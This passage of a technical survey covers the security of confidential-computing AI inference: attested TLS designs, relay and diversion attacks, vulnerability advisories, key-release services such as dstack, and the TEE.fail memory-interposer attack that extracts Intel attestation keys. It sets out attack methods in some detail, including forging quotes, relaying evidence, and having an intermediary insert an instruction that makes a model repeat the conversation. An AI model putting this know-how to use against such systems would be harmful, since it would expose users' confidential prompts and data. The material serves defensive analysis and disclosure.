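*Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (Knauth, Steiner and colleagues, 2018), from Intel Labs, describes an early version of attested TLS for SGX, Intel's single-program TEE. The program inside the TEE generates a new authentication key pair each time it starts. It puts a hash of the public key in the data field of its attestation report and the evidence in an extra field of its TLS certificate. The client receives the certificate during the normal handshake, checks the evidence, and confirms that the hash matches the key in the certificate.

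This required no changes to TLS or its existing libraries, and the researchers built prototypes for three of those libraries. They also dropped the certificate authority. The server signs its own certificate, and the client relies on the hardware to establish the server's identity. In the paper, a link to a domain name is an optional extension.

### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

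A server can prepare its evidence before any client connects, as in RA-TLS, but the evidence then cannot contain the client's nonce. Slides from a talk at FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, show an attacker replaying such evidence to a client, which accepts it.

Producing the evidence during the handshake solves the freshness problem. Cocos AI, Ultraviolet's confidential computing system for AI, does this. According to *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, the client puts a 64-byte nonce in its first message. The server generates a key pair for this connection alone and, like OpenPcc's node, requests a report containing a hash of the nonce and the new public key. It sends the report in a certificate as the next part of the handshake. The client recalculates the hash before sending anything confidential. To accept these self-made certificates, the Cocos client turns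 off its library's normal certificate check and relies on its own code, so a bug in that code could leave the connection unchecked.

The third option is to finish an ordinary handshake first and then send the evidence over the encrypted connection. Flashbots, an organisation that builds infrastructure for the Ethereum blockchain, used this method for a time and describes it in *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance*. Both ends of a TLS connection can derive an additional value, called exported keying material, from the connection's secrets. The server puts this value in its attestation report, and the client compares it with its own. An attacker between them would need a separate connection to each, and because the two connections have different secrets, the values wouldn't match. The connection can carry data before this check is done, so the client has to hold back its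 prompt until the check succeeds.

### Diversion to another genuine machine

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026), presented at the ASIA CCS security conference, analyses Intel's RA-TLS and TLS-a, an IETF proposal that adds fresh evidence. The paper uses ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. The model treats encryption and signatures as unbreakable and lets the attacker read, drop or alter any message on the network and invent new ones. ProVerif either proves that a stated property holds in every possible run or looks for a run that violates it.

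The researchers compared the goals of TLS with those of attestation. TLS is supposed to give the client a certified, long-term identity for the server and proof that this server took part in the handshake. Attestation is supposed to give the client intact, fresh evidence about the server's configuration, tied to a key. Both protocols replace the TLS goals with the attestation goals because they send the evidence instead of the normal certificate, so the client learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is.

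An attacker can therefore divert the connection to any machine, anywhere, that runs the same software in a TEE. This is harmless as long as that machine's TEE is secure. But the clinic company may have chosen a provider because it trusts the staff and physical security at one data centre, and its client would also accept a machine in the attacker's possession. If the attacker has broken the TEE on that one machine, for example by extracting the hardware keys that sign reports, every client that accepts the same software is exposed.

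The failure is in server authentication, which ordinary TLS already provides. If the client also requires a normal certificate for the provider's domain name, the attacker must obtain the provider's authentication key as well.

### The relay attack

A second analysis started from a model in which the diversion problem was already fixed. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet presented it at ESORICS, another security conference, in September 2026 under the title *Intra-handshake.fail*. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft, summarise the results. This model also allows the private half of the server's authentication key to leak. The attack then has three parties:

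| Party | What it has | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client | A fresh nonce and the right reference values | Checks the evidence, accepts it and sends the prompt |
| Attacker's machine | A copy of the genuine machine's authentication key and control of the network path | Obtains evidence from the genuine machine, passes it to the client, and sets up the encryption with a *y* of its own |
| Genuine machine | A working TEE and approved software | Produces valid evidence, and answers the prompt if the attacker forwards it |

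The client's checks all pass, but the attacker has read everything. If the attacker forwards the prompt, the client even gets the correct answer from the correct model. The attack works because the evidence is not linked to the shared secret *g*^*xy* of the client's own connection. The evidence shows that a TEE generated a certain authentication key, but the attacker has that key too.

The researchers tested seven values that a server might put in the report's data field to tie it to the connection. All of them failed:

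| Value in the report | Why the attacker can match it | Where it is used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Client's TLS nonce | The client sends it unencrypted | Meta's Private Processing, originally |
| Client's attestation nonce | The client sends it unencrypted | |
| Early exporter | With no key from an earlier session, anyone can calculate it from the client's first message | |
| Server's public key | The attacker has the private half | RA-TLS |
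| Attestation nonce and early exporter | As above for each | |
| Attestation nonce and public key | As above for each | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI 0.8.2, Meta's updated specification |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public key | As above for each | An IETF draft, in its sixth version |

Meta's Private Processing runs AI features for WhatsApp in TEEs, and Contrast is a system for running confidential containers. The combinations fail because an attacker who can match each value can also match their combined hash.

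ProVerif checked three properties, each linking the evidence to a different secret in the client's connection: the shared secret *g*^*xy* (G1), the key that encrypts the client's handshake messages (G2), and the key that encrypts its application data (G3). A client needs G3 to know that only the attested machine can read its prompt. G3 implies G2, and G2 implies G1. According to Miladinovic and colleagues, none of the designs achieved even G1, so none achieved G2 or G3.

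The proposed repair achieves G2 by changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. The researchers suspect that evidence sent during the handshake cannot achieve G3, and the order of events in TLS 1.3 makes this plausible. The key for application data depends on a hash of all the server's handshake messages, including the certificate that carries the evidence. To achieve G3, the evidence would therefore have to contain a value that depends on the evidence itself. Exported keying material avoids this problem because both ends calculate it after those messages.

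The model covers only Diffie-Hellman handshakes in which the server authenticates itself and the client does not. But an ordinary review can miss this type of flaw. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system without using formal methods and did not find the relay attack.

### What CVE-2026-33697 covers

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) mentions CVE-2026-33697, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, together with Meta's and Edgeless Systems' products. However, NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* covers only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, on both AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX. To exploit the flaw, an attacker must first extract the TLS private key from the TEE, through physical access to the server or through attacks that leak secrets from the processor. Cocos redesigned its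 attested TLS in version 0.7.0, but the flaw remained. There was no patch when the entry appeared on 26 March 2026.

Contrast's vulnerability has a separate entry, CVE-2026-100835, with different requirements for the attacker. According to the advisory, reproduced in OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026), versions before 1.16.0 accepted any valid report with the right software measurements and firmware versions, whichever machine had produced it. An attacker who could intercept the traffic needed only to forge reports on, or extract secrets from, a single TEE machine in their physical possession. They could buy a server and attack it without entering the provider's data centre.

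Cocos AI generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to extract each one during the handshake. Someone who can do that to a TEE may also be able to read the prompts directly from its memory, without a relay. Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. That is a fair description of the result, although Anjuna sells confidential computing software and so has an interest in defending the technology.

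Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues give the Cocos flaw a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. They compare this with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several hardware attacks on TEEs and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison is misleading because an attacker may need one of those hardware attacks to get the key.

The researchers also point out that an attacker may be able to obtain a key without breaking into the TEE. Software inside the virtual machine generates the TLS key using random numbers, which may be predictable if their source is faulty. The attestation report would look equally valid even if an attacker could guess the key. Some AMD Zen 5 processors had a bug that made them return poor random values while reporting success, though the researchers do not show that this compromised any attested TLS product.

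### Replies from vendors and the IETF

The researchers informed the first vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem on 27 February 2026, and Miladinovic and colleagues conceded that their design depended entirely on the private key staying in the TEE. *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, later announced a new design that achieves G2. In August 2026, Cocos AI published two further advisories with scores of 9.1. According to one, its client could accept SEV-SNP evidence with an empty or missing data field. The client then cannot check that the machine it is talking to produced the report, and an attacker needs no stolen key.

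Edgeless Systems published its advisory on the relay attack in July. From the description of the flaw, the remedy appears to be accepting reports only from specific, trusted machines. Participants in the IETF discussions asked how a client would obtain the genuine chips' identifiers. The researchers' September draft still lists Contrast as vulnerable. It also lists Meta's system, and its table of published advisories contains none from Meta. Privasys, another vendor, retired its version in September and switched to attestation after the handshake.

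SEAT is the IETF working group for attested TLS. According to slides by Sardar (2026), who argued for creating it, SEAT is the first IETF group whose charter requires formal analysis. In July 2026 the writers of an earlier proposal for sending attestation evidence during the handshake withdrew it. A successor, still under discussion, puts a different value in the report and adds a second attestation after the handshake. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues object that the new value still contains no shared secret. They also see no reason to keep the first attestation if the second prevents the relay attack, especially since a long connection needs repeated attestation anyway.

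Sardar has a stake in this dispute. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed a design with attestation after the handshake. But other IETF participants have independently reproduced the attacks, and the case for exported keying material does not depend on who makes it. There is no finished standard yet that developers can ask a provider to support, but they can ask whether the report contains a value derived from the connection's secrets and whether the client compares it before sending the prompt.

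### The cost of a fresh report

Tying each report to one connection means producing a report for each connection. Flashbots measured about 39 ms to produce one TDX report on Google Cloud. Two requests at once took almost exactly twice as long, because a single Intel program signs the reports for all the TDX virtual machines on a physical computer. One computer can therefore attest at most

1 / 0.039 s ≈ 26 new connections per second.

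If 200 clients connect at once, the last one waits nearly eight seconds. Checking a report takes a client about 0.5 ms once it has stored the necessary certificates, so almost all the delay is on the server.

The limit applies to new connections, and each connection can carry many prompts if the client keeps it open. At 26 per second, a computer can attest about 92,000 connections in an hour. The limit would hardly affect a customer's server that holds one connection all day. It matters more when each request opens a new connection, or when thousands of clients reconnect after an update. A GPU adds its own report, and OpenPcc's prototype took about two seconds to collect and verify both reports, then reused the result for five minutes.

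Flashbots had to send large amounts of data to many machines over many short connections, so it stopped producing a report for each connection. In its new design, one TLS connection runs inside another. The outer connection uses an ordinary certificate for the domain name. The inner one uses a certificate that the TEE made in advance and that contains the evidence. Clients can check this certificate once and remember it. The first handshake took 0.6 ms, and the second added about 0.35 ms. Speed fell by 15% for a 512 KB transfer, mostly because of the second handshake. Encrypting everything twice added about 6% to the time per byte.

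The drawback is that the inner certificate contains no client nonce. Flashbots acknowledges that a client therefore cannot tell how old the evidence is, beyond the limit set by a short validity period. As in RA-TLS, the evidence also identifies an authentication key, so protection against a relay depends on that key staying in the TEE. The outer certificate makes a relay harder for an outsider but does not stop the provider, who may keep that certificate's private key outside the TEE.

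### TLSLatch

Gu, Chen and colleagues proposed another repair in September 2026, called TLSLatch. They first define the problem in a way that covers both diversion and relay. In an endpoint-substitution relay, the client accepts a receiver whose plaintext the attacker can read, and the attacker passes the request to the genuine service so that everything appears to work. For a secret request *p*, the attacker wins if three things happen together:

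Accept(client) ∧ Send(*p*) ∧ Recover(*p*).

That is, the client's checks pass, the client sends *p*, and the attacker obtains it. The paper gives two ways for the attacker to succeed, both of which involve being able to pass the check on the service's identity. In the first, the attacker also has access to a live TEE that meets the client's policy. In the second, the attacker has a copy of the secret that the evidence authenticates and can use ordinary hardware. If one key serves both as the service's identity and as the key in the evidence, stealing it is enough for the second attack. The two keys should therefore be separate, so that this attack requires stealing both.

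TLSLatch keeps the normal certificate for identity and attests *Y* = *g*^*y*, the public value that the server contributes to this connection's encryption. A small program in the confidential virtual machine watches for *Y* leaving through a live local connection and requests a report containing

*b* = H(role ‖ group ‖ *Y*),

where the role is "server" and the group identifies the type of Diffie-Hellman exchange. On the client's computer, another program lets the first handshake message through and holds back everything after it. It calculates *b* from the *Y* that the client received, and releases the traffic only if the report matches. After that it steps aside, and the data travels over normal TLS. The application, its TLS library and its certificates need no changes.

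An attacker who has stolen the certificate key can substitute a different *Y*, but no valid report will match it. The attacker can instead forward the genuine *Y*, and the client will accept the connection, but the attacker cannot decrypt the request without knowing *y*. Gu, Chen and colleagues prove this by hand under four assumptions. The most demanding is that the program in the TEE attests only to values that its own TLS software generated, and that *y* never leaves the TEE. The attack still works if the attacker obtains *y* or controls a broken TEE that the client accepts. The proof also requires switching off the TLS features that let a client resume an earlier session or send data in its first message.

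This conflicts with the position of Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues that a report must contain a shared secret to prevent relays, because *Y* is public. TLSLatch instead relies on trusted software to confirm where *Y* came from, which adds that software to the trusted computing base.

The researchers tested TLSLatch on a server with a Chinese Hygon processor, whose confidential virtual machines resemble AMD's, and with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. They opened a new connection for each request and averaged the times after removing the five fastest and five slowest of every 50. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 56.9% to 65.5% less time than the open-source gateway TNG when TNG ran one TLS connection inside another. For 64 MB requests, TLSLatch took 43.8% to 82.4% less time than Alibaba's method, which encrypts the data a second time and converts it to text.

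The 1 KB result is more relevant to a typical text prompt. Neither comparison shows the extra time over plain TLS, and results on Hygon hardware may not carry over to TDX. TLSLatch still needs one report per connection, so at Flashbots' speed a TDX computer could accept only about 26 new connections per second. For busier services, TLSLatch has a batch mode in which one report covers many connections, but the client may then send its prompts before it finds out whether its connections ended in the right machine.

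### The answer key in Venice's encryption

Even if a client correctly encrypts its prompt to an attested machine, the answer can still be exposed on the way back. Venice resells access to AI models, some of which run in other companies' TEEs. Its end-to-end encryption is supposed to stop Venice's own servers from reading conversations as they pass through. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in this encryption that a researcher called KTibow reported in November 2026.

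The client encrypts the prompt so that only the TEE can read it, and the TEE encrypts the answer to the client's key. In the format that Venice used, which NEAR AI designed and Phala kept for older clients, that key was sent in an unencrypted header. Venice's server rewrote this header on every request, so a Venice employee, or anyone who broke into the server, could substitute their own key and decrypt the answer. KTibow added that Venice or Phala could insert an instruction to repeat the whole conversation, which would also expose the earlier prompts.

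OpenPcc's client also sends its public key outside the encryption, but the inference node needs that key to decrypt the prompt. If the gateway replaces it, decryption fails and there is no answer to steal. Venice's format used a separate key for the answer, so someone in between could replace that key and choose who would receive the answer, while the prompt still decrypted normally and the evidence remained valid.

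The code was public, and four volunteer reviews since March had looked at it without noticing the problem. One of them was Miller's own.

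## Releasing keys only to attested software: the dstack key service

Attested TLS relies on keys that a server can discard when it restarts. An AI service also needs keys that last, because it may keep encrypted model weights or customer files on disk and use a certificate that clients recognise from one day to the next. The key that encrypts a TEE's memory can't be used for this because it disappears at every restart. A large service also starts and stops machines all the time, so it needs long-lived secrets that several machines can share, according to *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, a company that sells such services.

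A chip can derive a storage key from its own secret, as Intel's SGX does. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes two drawbacks of this approach. No other machine can decrypt the data, even if it runs identical software, so the data is lost if the server breaks. Nobody can change the chip's root key either, so if it leaks, that machine remains unsafe even after the original flaw is patched.

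The alternative is attestation-gated key release, in which a separate key service hands over a key only after checking the requester's attestation report.

### Key release step by step

Confidential AI gives the example of a company that has spent millions of dollars training a model and wants to license it to a customer, who will run it on the customer's own infrastructure. If the customer gets the weights in readable form, it can copy them. With attestation-gated key release, the process could go like this:

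1. The model company encrypts the weights and gives the customer the encrypted file. It gives the decryption key to a key service, along with a policy listing the measurements that may receive it.
2. The customer starts a server in a TEE. The server generates a temporary key pair and obtains an attestation report containing the public key.
3. The server sends the report to the key service, which verifies it and looks for the measurement in the policy.
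4. If the measurement is there, the key service encrypts the decryption key to the public key in the report and sends it.
5. The server decrypts first the key and then the weights, both inside the TEE.

According to AWS, Amazon's key service responds this way to Amazon's own TEEs. An attacker who replays an old report gains nothing, because only the server that made the report can open the reply. If the customer changes the server program to copy the weights to disk, the measurement changes and the key service does not release the key.

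Releasing keys this way works only if the attestation report identifies the program requesting the key. In Confidential AI's system, many programs share one confidential virtual machine and therefore one launch measurement. Any of them could have obtained the others' secrets, so the company had to add a separate way to identify each program.

The customer also has to trust the key service. In *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), Trail of Bits warns that connecting a TEE to an outside key service brings new threats, even when the same company provides both, and that operational risks remain even when the cryptography is correct.

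### How dstack decides who gets keys

dstack is the open-source system under Phala's and NEAR AI's services. It runs ordinary containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need, inside TDX virtual machines. Zhou, Wang and Yin, who designed it, work at Phala.

The key service holds one root key and calculates all other keys from it. Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, an early draft of the design, give this formula for a storage key:

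*K* = KDF(root key, (deployer, application hash, nonce, "seal", epoch)),

where KDF is a key derivation function, which always gives the same output for the same inputs but doesn't allow anyone to work back to the root key. Two machines running the same application can therefore get the same key, and a machine that replaces a broken one can read its data.

In this formula, any update to the application changes its hash and so its key. But in the dstack software that the security firm zkSecurity reviewed, an application keeps its original identifier after an update, according to the firm's *Audit of dstack* (2025). The new version can therefore get the same keys and read the old data. A malicious update can do the same, so the protection depends on the list of approved versions.

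Each application has a manifest, a file that names its containers, startup script and settings. When the virtual machine starts, it adds a hash of the manifest to a TDX register. It then opens an attested TLS connection to the key service, and each side checks the other's report. According to Phala's *KMS and Key Delivery*, the key service compares the measurements with the approved values, derives the keys and sends them over this connection.

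The approved values can be stored in a smart contract, a program that the computers in a blockchain network each store and run identically. Like a transparency log, the blockchain keeps a public record of every change. Phala's documentation describes a shared contract that Phala operates and a separate one for each application, which belongs to whoever deployed it.

| What the contract approves | Who controls the list | What a malicious entry could allow |
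| --- | --- | --- |
| Key-service machines | Phala | A false key service that copies keys |
| Operating-system images | Phala | An operating system that copies an approved application's keys |
| Application manifests | The application's owner | A new version that logs prompts |
| Physical machines | The application's owner | Release of keys to a machine whose TEE an attacker has broken |

Phala tells owners in its documentation that nobody can run a new container image under an old approved hash, which is true only if the manifest identifies each image by its own hash. zkSecurity found that a manifest could instead use a label such as "latest", which would let anyone with access to the image store replace the program behind the label without changing the attestation. Phala agreed to make hashes mandatory in its instructions for production systems.

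The manifest also lists the names of the application's environment variables, such as API_KEY, but not their values. The owner encrypts the values with a public key before uploading them. zkSecurity pointed out that someone who controls the host can also get that key and substitute their own values. Phala documented the problem and planned a way to authenticate the values.

### How customers can check the key service

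The key service runs in its own TEE. The shared contract records the hash of the key service's program and the TDX quote of the first key-service machine, which creates the root key. Later machines must be registered in the contract and pass the first machine's checks before they can take part. Anyone can check the service by comparing the recorded quote and hash with the published source code.

According to Phala, a new key service starts in a setup mode that accepts unauthenticated, unencrypted connections. The operator tells the service to create its keys, registers its attestation on the blockchain if the system uses contracts, and restarts it in normal mode. Anyone on the network during setup could interfere with these messages, so the operator needs to check the attestation before registering it. If the system doesn't use contracts, customers have no public record of which machine created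 the root key.

### Adding a report from Google

On Google Cloud, dstack combines the TDX quote with a report from a virtual TPM. A TPM (trusted platform module) is a security chip that records measurements of a computer's startup and signs them. Google runs the virtual version as software for each virtual machine.

Phala's *Attestation Integration* gives the procedure. The virtual machine obtains a TDX quote, hashes it, and asks the virtual TPM to sign that hash together with the startup measurements. The key service checks Intel's signature on the first report and Google's on the second, compares the measurements, and confirms that

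data in the TPM report = SHA-256(TDX quote).

Intel's signature is evidence that the processor shields the virtual machine's memory from Google. Google's signature helps if someone has learned to forge TDX quotes, perhaps by extracting a key from their own server, because a forged quote alone no longer passes.

According to Phala, the hash ensures that both reports come from the same virtual machine. But a TPM will sign any hash software gives it, so an attacker with a forged quote could rent a Google machine and have its TPM sign the quote's hash. The key service can detect this only if the startup measurements show that the rented machine is running different software. Phala describes these measurements as an extra layer and relies mainly on the TDX registers.

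The second signature does not protect against Google, which controls both the host and the virtual TPM. Google can also stop the service from getting keys by refusing to sign. But Google cannot obtain keys through the TPM alone, because the TDX quote must also pass verification.

dstack can run on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves as well. There, Amazon's certificates are the only root, so customers depend on the cloud company both to isolate the program and to vouch for the isolation.

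### SeSeMI gives the user a veto

*SeSeMI* (Hu, Wu et al., 2024) describes a key service for three-party settings. In its example, a hospital has trained a model to predict disease, patients send it their records, and neither wants the cloud company to see anything. The model runs on a serverless platform, so the cloud starts and stops servers as requests arrive. Patients cannot attest a server that does not exist yet, so they attest the key service, which runs all the time in an SGX enclave and attests the servers for them.

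The hospital gives the key service a key for the model, and each patient gives it a key for their requests. Both also state which program may use their key. When a server asks for the keys, it and the key service attest to each other. The server has to know that it is talking to the real key service, and the key service has to know which program the server runs. If *m* is the model, *e* the measurement of the server's program and *u* the patient, the key service releases both keys only if

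(*m*, *e*, *u*) ∈ *A*(hospital) and (*m*, *e*, *u*) ∈ *A*(patient),

where *A* is the set of combinations that each party has approved. The hospital cannot switch to a program that logs requests unless the patient approves the new measurement.

dstack gives this power to the application's owner. For the clinic software company from the earlier sections, the owner would usually be the AI provider. The company can check the provider's software before sending a prompt, but it has no vote on which version gets the keys to data already stored.

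SeSeMI's veto would be hard to manage for a large service, because every update changes *e* and needs every user's approval. The measurement covers only the code that loads and runs the model, so the hospital could replace the model without the patient's approval. Hu and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks, and assume that the enclave code has no vulnerabilities.

### Who can change the policy

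dstack's project page states that its key service enforces the policies in the smart contracts and that operators "cannot bypass these checks". But not every application on Phala's cloud uses the contracts. Phala also offers a free, centralised key service, where owners update their software with a direct call to Phala's programming interface. Lit Protocol, which runs on dstack, explains its choice of the contract version by noting that otherwise the provider's backend decides which machines get keys.

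An attack in June 2026 showed the difference. Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) reports that some of its API functions did not check whether the person changing a virtual machine owned it. An attacker used this to replace the startup script on about 100 machines with one that copied their secrets to an outside server. The machines restarted, received their keys and ran the script. A customer noticed the attack, and the fix came about 17 hours after the first change to a customer's machine. Only applications on the centralised key service were affected.

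The TEEs and the attestation worked correctly throughout. The startup script is part of the manifest, so changing it altered the measurement, but the centralised service still released the keys. zkSecurity had found a similar weakness a year earlier in dstack's test setup, whose key service never compared the manifest's hash with an approved value. Phala responded by extending the documentation.

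With the contracts, the attacker would have needed the owner's signature to approve the new script. This requirement protects the owner from Phala and from anyone who breaks into Phala's backend, but it doesn't protect the owner's customers from the owner. Zhou and Yin describe a "stealthy deployer attack", in which the owner runs a harmless program until users trust it, switches to a version that copies their data, and then switches back to hide the evidence. They propose making every change of authorisation on the blockchain, where anyone can see it.

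Someone still has to notice the new hash and find out what the new version does. By default, a single administrator can change the list with immediate effect, which leaves no time for this. Phala's *On-chain Governance Model* recommends that production systems add a delay of 24 to 72 hours before a change takes effect and a wallet that needs approval from at least two thirds of five to seven signers, drawn from at least two organisations. Both are optional, but Phala's *Threat Model and Security Guarantees* lists them among the protections the system provides, so a customer should check the actual contract. Enough signers acting together can still approve a malicious version if nobody objects during the delay.

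Phala keeps some power even with the contracts because it operates the shared one. According to Zhou and colleagues, changes to the operating-system list and the key service need several signatures. The key service also reads the contracts, usually through companies that provide access to the blockchain. A dishonest provider could report that a malicious version is approved. Phala recommends using several providers, a safeguard that fails only if all of them are compromised.

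### Old versions and old data

Approving a new version does not remove the old one from the approved list. A notice from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in dstack versions before 0.5.4 that let an attacker prepare a disk that the virtual machine accepted as encrypted but that recorded everything in plaintext. If the old operating-system image is still approved, a malicious host can start it, pass attestation, receive the application's keys and read whatever the application writes to the disk.

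The owner of the list can delete the old entry, but has to remember to do so. Requiring a minimum version number would exclude older versions automatically. Gramine's *Attestation and Secret Provisioning*, the documentation for a system that runs programs in SGX, describes a check that accepts a given security version or any higher one. A list of hashes can't support this check, because a hash doesn't show which version is newer. The version number helps only if developers raise it after every security fix.

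The same problem applies to processor firmware. Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) reports that until February, dstack's verifier showed whether a machine's firmware was outdated or revoked but did not reject the machine. More seriously, the library for checking quotes did not confirm the identity of the Intel program that signs them, so it could accept quotes signed by an unauthorised program. Phala fixed both flaws and found no sign of exploitation. Owners of older application contracts still have to upgrade them to require current firmware. zkSecurity had already found in 2025 that the same library ignored Intel's lists of revoked certificates. Its audit did not cover the library as a whole, or most of the key service, and it recommended separate audits of both.

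A host can roll back data as well as software. Suppose a clinic deletes a patient's file and the host later restores a copy of the encrypted disk from before the deletion. The keys haven't changed, so the application can open the disk and the file is back. Zhou and colleagues suggest a counter that rises with every important update, so that the application can reject a copy whose counter is lower than the latest count. Developers have to build this themselves and store the latest count somewhere the host cannot roll back.

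### Revocation

To revoke a version, the owner removes its measurement from the contract, and the key service stops giving it keys. If the contract has a delay, it applies to removals too, even in an emergency. Suppose developers discover at noon on Monday that an approved version leaks prompts, and the signers approve its removal at 1 p.m. With a 48-hour delay, any machine that starts this version before 1 p.m. on Wednesday still gets the keys. Phala chose this design so that people can review every change, and advises owners to plan for the delay. Allowing immediate removals would prevent this problem, but would also let the signers shut down a service without warning.

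A revoked machine keeps the keys it already has. Zhou and Yin propose changing the keys regularly and withholding the new ones from revoked machines. The machine then loses access to new data, but an attacker can still read any data they copied along with the old key. If the root key may have leaked, Zhou and colleagues would replace it and keep both the old and new keys valid while applications re-encrypt their data. During that period, a leaked key would still decrypt data that has not yet been re-encrypted.

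Revoking a measurement is also the wrong remedy when the software is sound but one machine has leaked its keys. Every machine running that software has the same measurement, so revoking it also cuts off machines whose keys have not leaked. Phala proposed this remedy in February, when researchers objected that dstack's attested TLS does not tie its evidence to individual sessions. Removing the compromised machine from the application's list of approved hardware would cut off only that machine, but this does not work if the owner has chosen to accept any machine.

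### A compromised key service

Anyone who has the root key can calculate the keys of every application that depends on it, and could decrypt those applications' disks and environment variables if they can get the encrypted data. In the design that Zhou and colleagues describe, dstack's gateway, which receives traffic for the applications, also derives its TLS certificate from these keys. An attacker with the root key could therefore impersonate the gateway and read new prompts, even if the provider stores none. Recorded TLS 1.3 traffic would stay secret, since the certificate's key alone cannot decrypt it. SeSeMI lacks this protection because it encrypts requests directly with the key that the patient stored in the key service, so an attacker who steals that key can also read requests recorded earlier.

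Zhou and Yin acknowledge that the key service is a single point of failure and argue that a program this small is easier to review. Hu and colleagues suggest running several key services for different users, which limits the damage each can cause but doesn't prevent it.

A stronger remedy is to split the root key. The dstack paper describes two ways of running several key-service machines. In the simple one, each machine has a full copy of the root key, so the service survives as long as one machine does, but an attacker needs to break only one. The other uses Shamir's secret sharing. To split a secret *s* so that any *t* machines can recover it, the system picks random numbers *a*₁ to *a*ₜ₋₁ and forms

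*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + … + *a*ₜ₋₁*x*ᵗ⁻¹,

calculated modulo a large prime. Each machine receives one point on this curve. With *t* = 3 the curve is a parabola, which any three points determine, while two points are compatible with every possible value of *s*. The machines can then derive application keys together, without any of them holding the whole root key.

Zhou and colleagues write that they have developed both versions. However, Phala's threat model calls the root key "currently a single point of trust" and lists splitting its generation as a future plan. Until then, every key's secrecy depends on the TEE of each machine that holds the root key. Splitting it would help less if all the machines used the same type of processor, because an attacker who broke into one could repeat the attack on the others.

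## Physical attacks on attested hardware: TEE.fail and DDRop

Clients and key services accept a machine because its report has a valid signature, and the machine's hardware protects the signing key. On Intel servers, an Intel-signed program called the Provisioning Certification Enclave holds a key specific to the machine and uses it to certify the keys that sign SGX and TDX quotes. This program also runs in a TEE, so its key is in the same kind of encrypted memory as a customer's prompts. Anyone who copies that key can use any computer to sign a report with any contents.

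### What the memory encryption leaves out

A server's memory modules are separate parts that plug into the main board. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a paper by Johnson, Makaram and colleagues that Intel dates to 2021, explains that SGX keeps programs apart with access controls inside the processor and uses encryption to protect data that leaves the processor. Encryption is the main barrier against someone who has opened the machine and can reach the memory.

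Intel weakened that barrier when it moved SGX from PCs to servers. According to Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, the older design could detect altered or replayed data but supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. The server design supports up to 1 TB and gives up both protections. It also encrypts deterministically. If a value *v* is stored at address *a* under key *K*, the memory always contains

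*C* = E(*K*, *a*, *v*).

Someone watching the memory traffic can see when the same value is written to the same address again, even though they cannot decrypt the data. If a calculation involving a secret uses only a few possible values, those repetitions can reveal the secret. The processor also cannot distinguish the latest ciphertext written to an address from an older one, because both decrypt correctly.

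TDX has an optional mode with stronger memory protection (Intel, 2025). For each small block of memory, it stores a short check value calculated from inputs that include the encrypted data, its address and a key. This detects data that someone has altered or moved. But none of the inputs records when the data was written, so an old block with its old check value still passes. The check values also take up space otherwise used for correcting memory errors, which makes the server less reliable.

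### TEE.fail

Researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and van Schaik LLC disclosed TEE.fail in October 2025. They used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its socket, to watch memory traffic on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. They built theirs for less than $1,000 with parts from second-hand marketplaces, and they say a hobbyist could do the same.

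The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a cloud operator already has. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, puts the time needed at three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a blockchain company that uses TEEs, puts it at about 15. Either would fit within an ordinary maintenance visit.

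Chuang and colleagues extracted the certification key from an Intel server with the status "UpToDate", meaning its firmware was current. They could then sign SGX and TDX reports without a TEE. According to the Ritual essay, one forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level. A client that checked measurements against a list of reference values would have rejected that quote, but the attacker could just as easily have used approved ones.

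Suppose the clinic software company's provider extracts the key from one of its own servers. It then runs the model on a hundred ordinary machines, which use the extracted key to answer the client's requests for evidence. Each report contains the client's nonce, the right public key and the approved measurement, 9f3a, and shows current firmware and debugging off. All the client's checks pass, and the provider can read every prompt. All hundred reports identify the same chip, but the client would notice this only if it recorded chip identities.

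The stolen Intel key also undermined NVIDIA's protection, although the researchers did not extract a key from a GPU. The client relies on measured software in the virtual machine to check that the GPU report comes from the same computer (see the section on dual attestation). If the TDX report is forged, the client no longer knows what that software is. The researchers could therefore present NVIDIA evidence from a different computer as their own. They ran two applications on dstack without any TEE, one of them a front end for a language model, and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

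The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine. A newer AMD feature hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it did not prevent the attack because an interposer reads the memory directly. The keys belonged to software in the virtual machine, and the researchers do not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. But a server's TLS authentication key is also a signing key, so an attacker might steal one in the same way.

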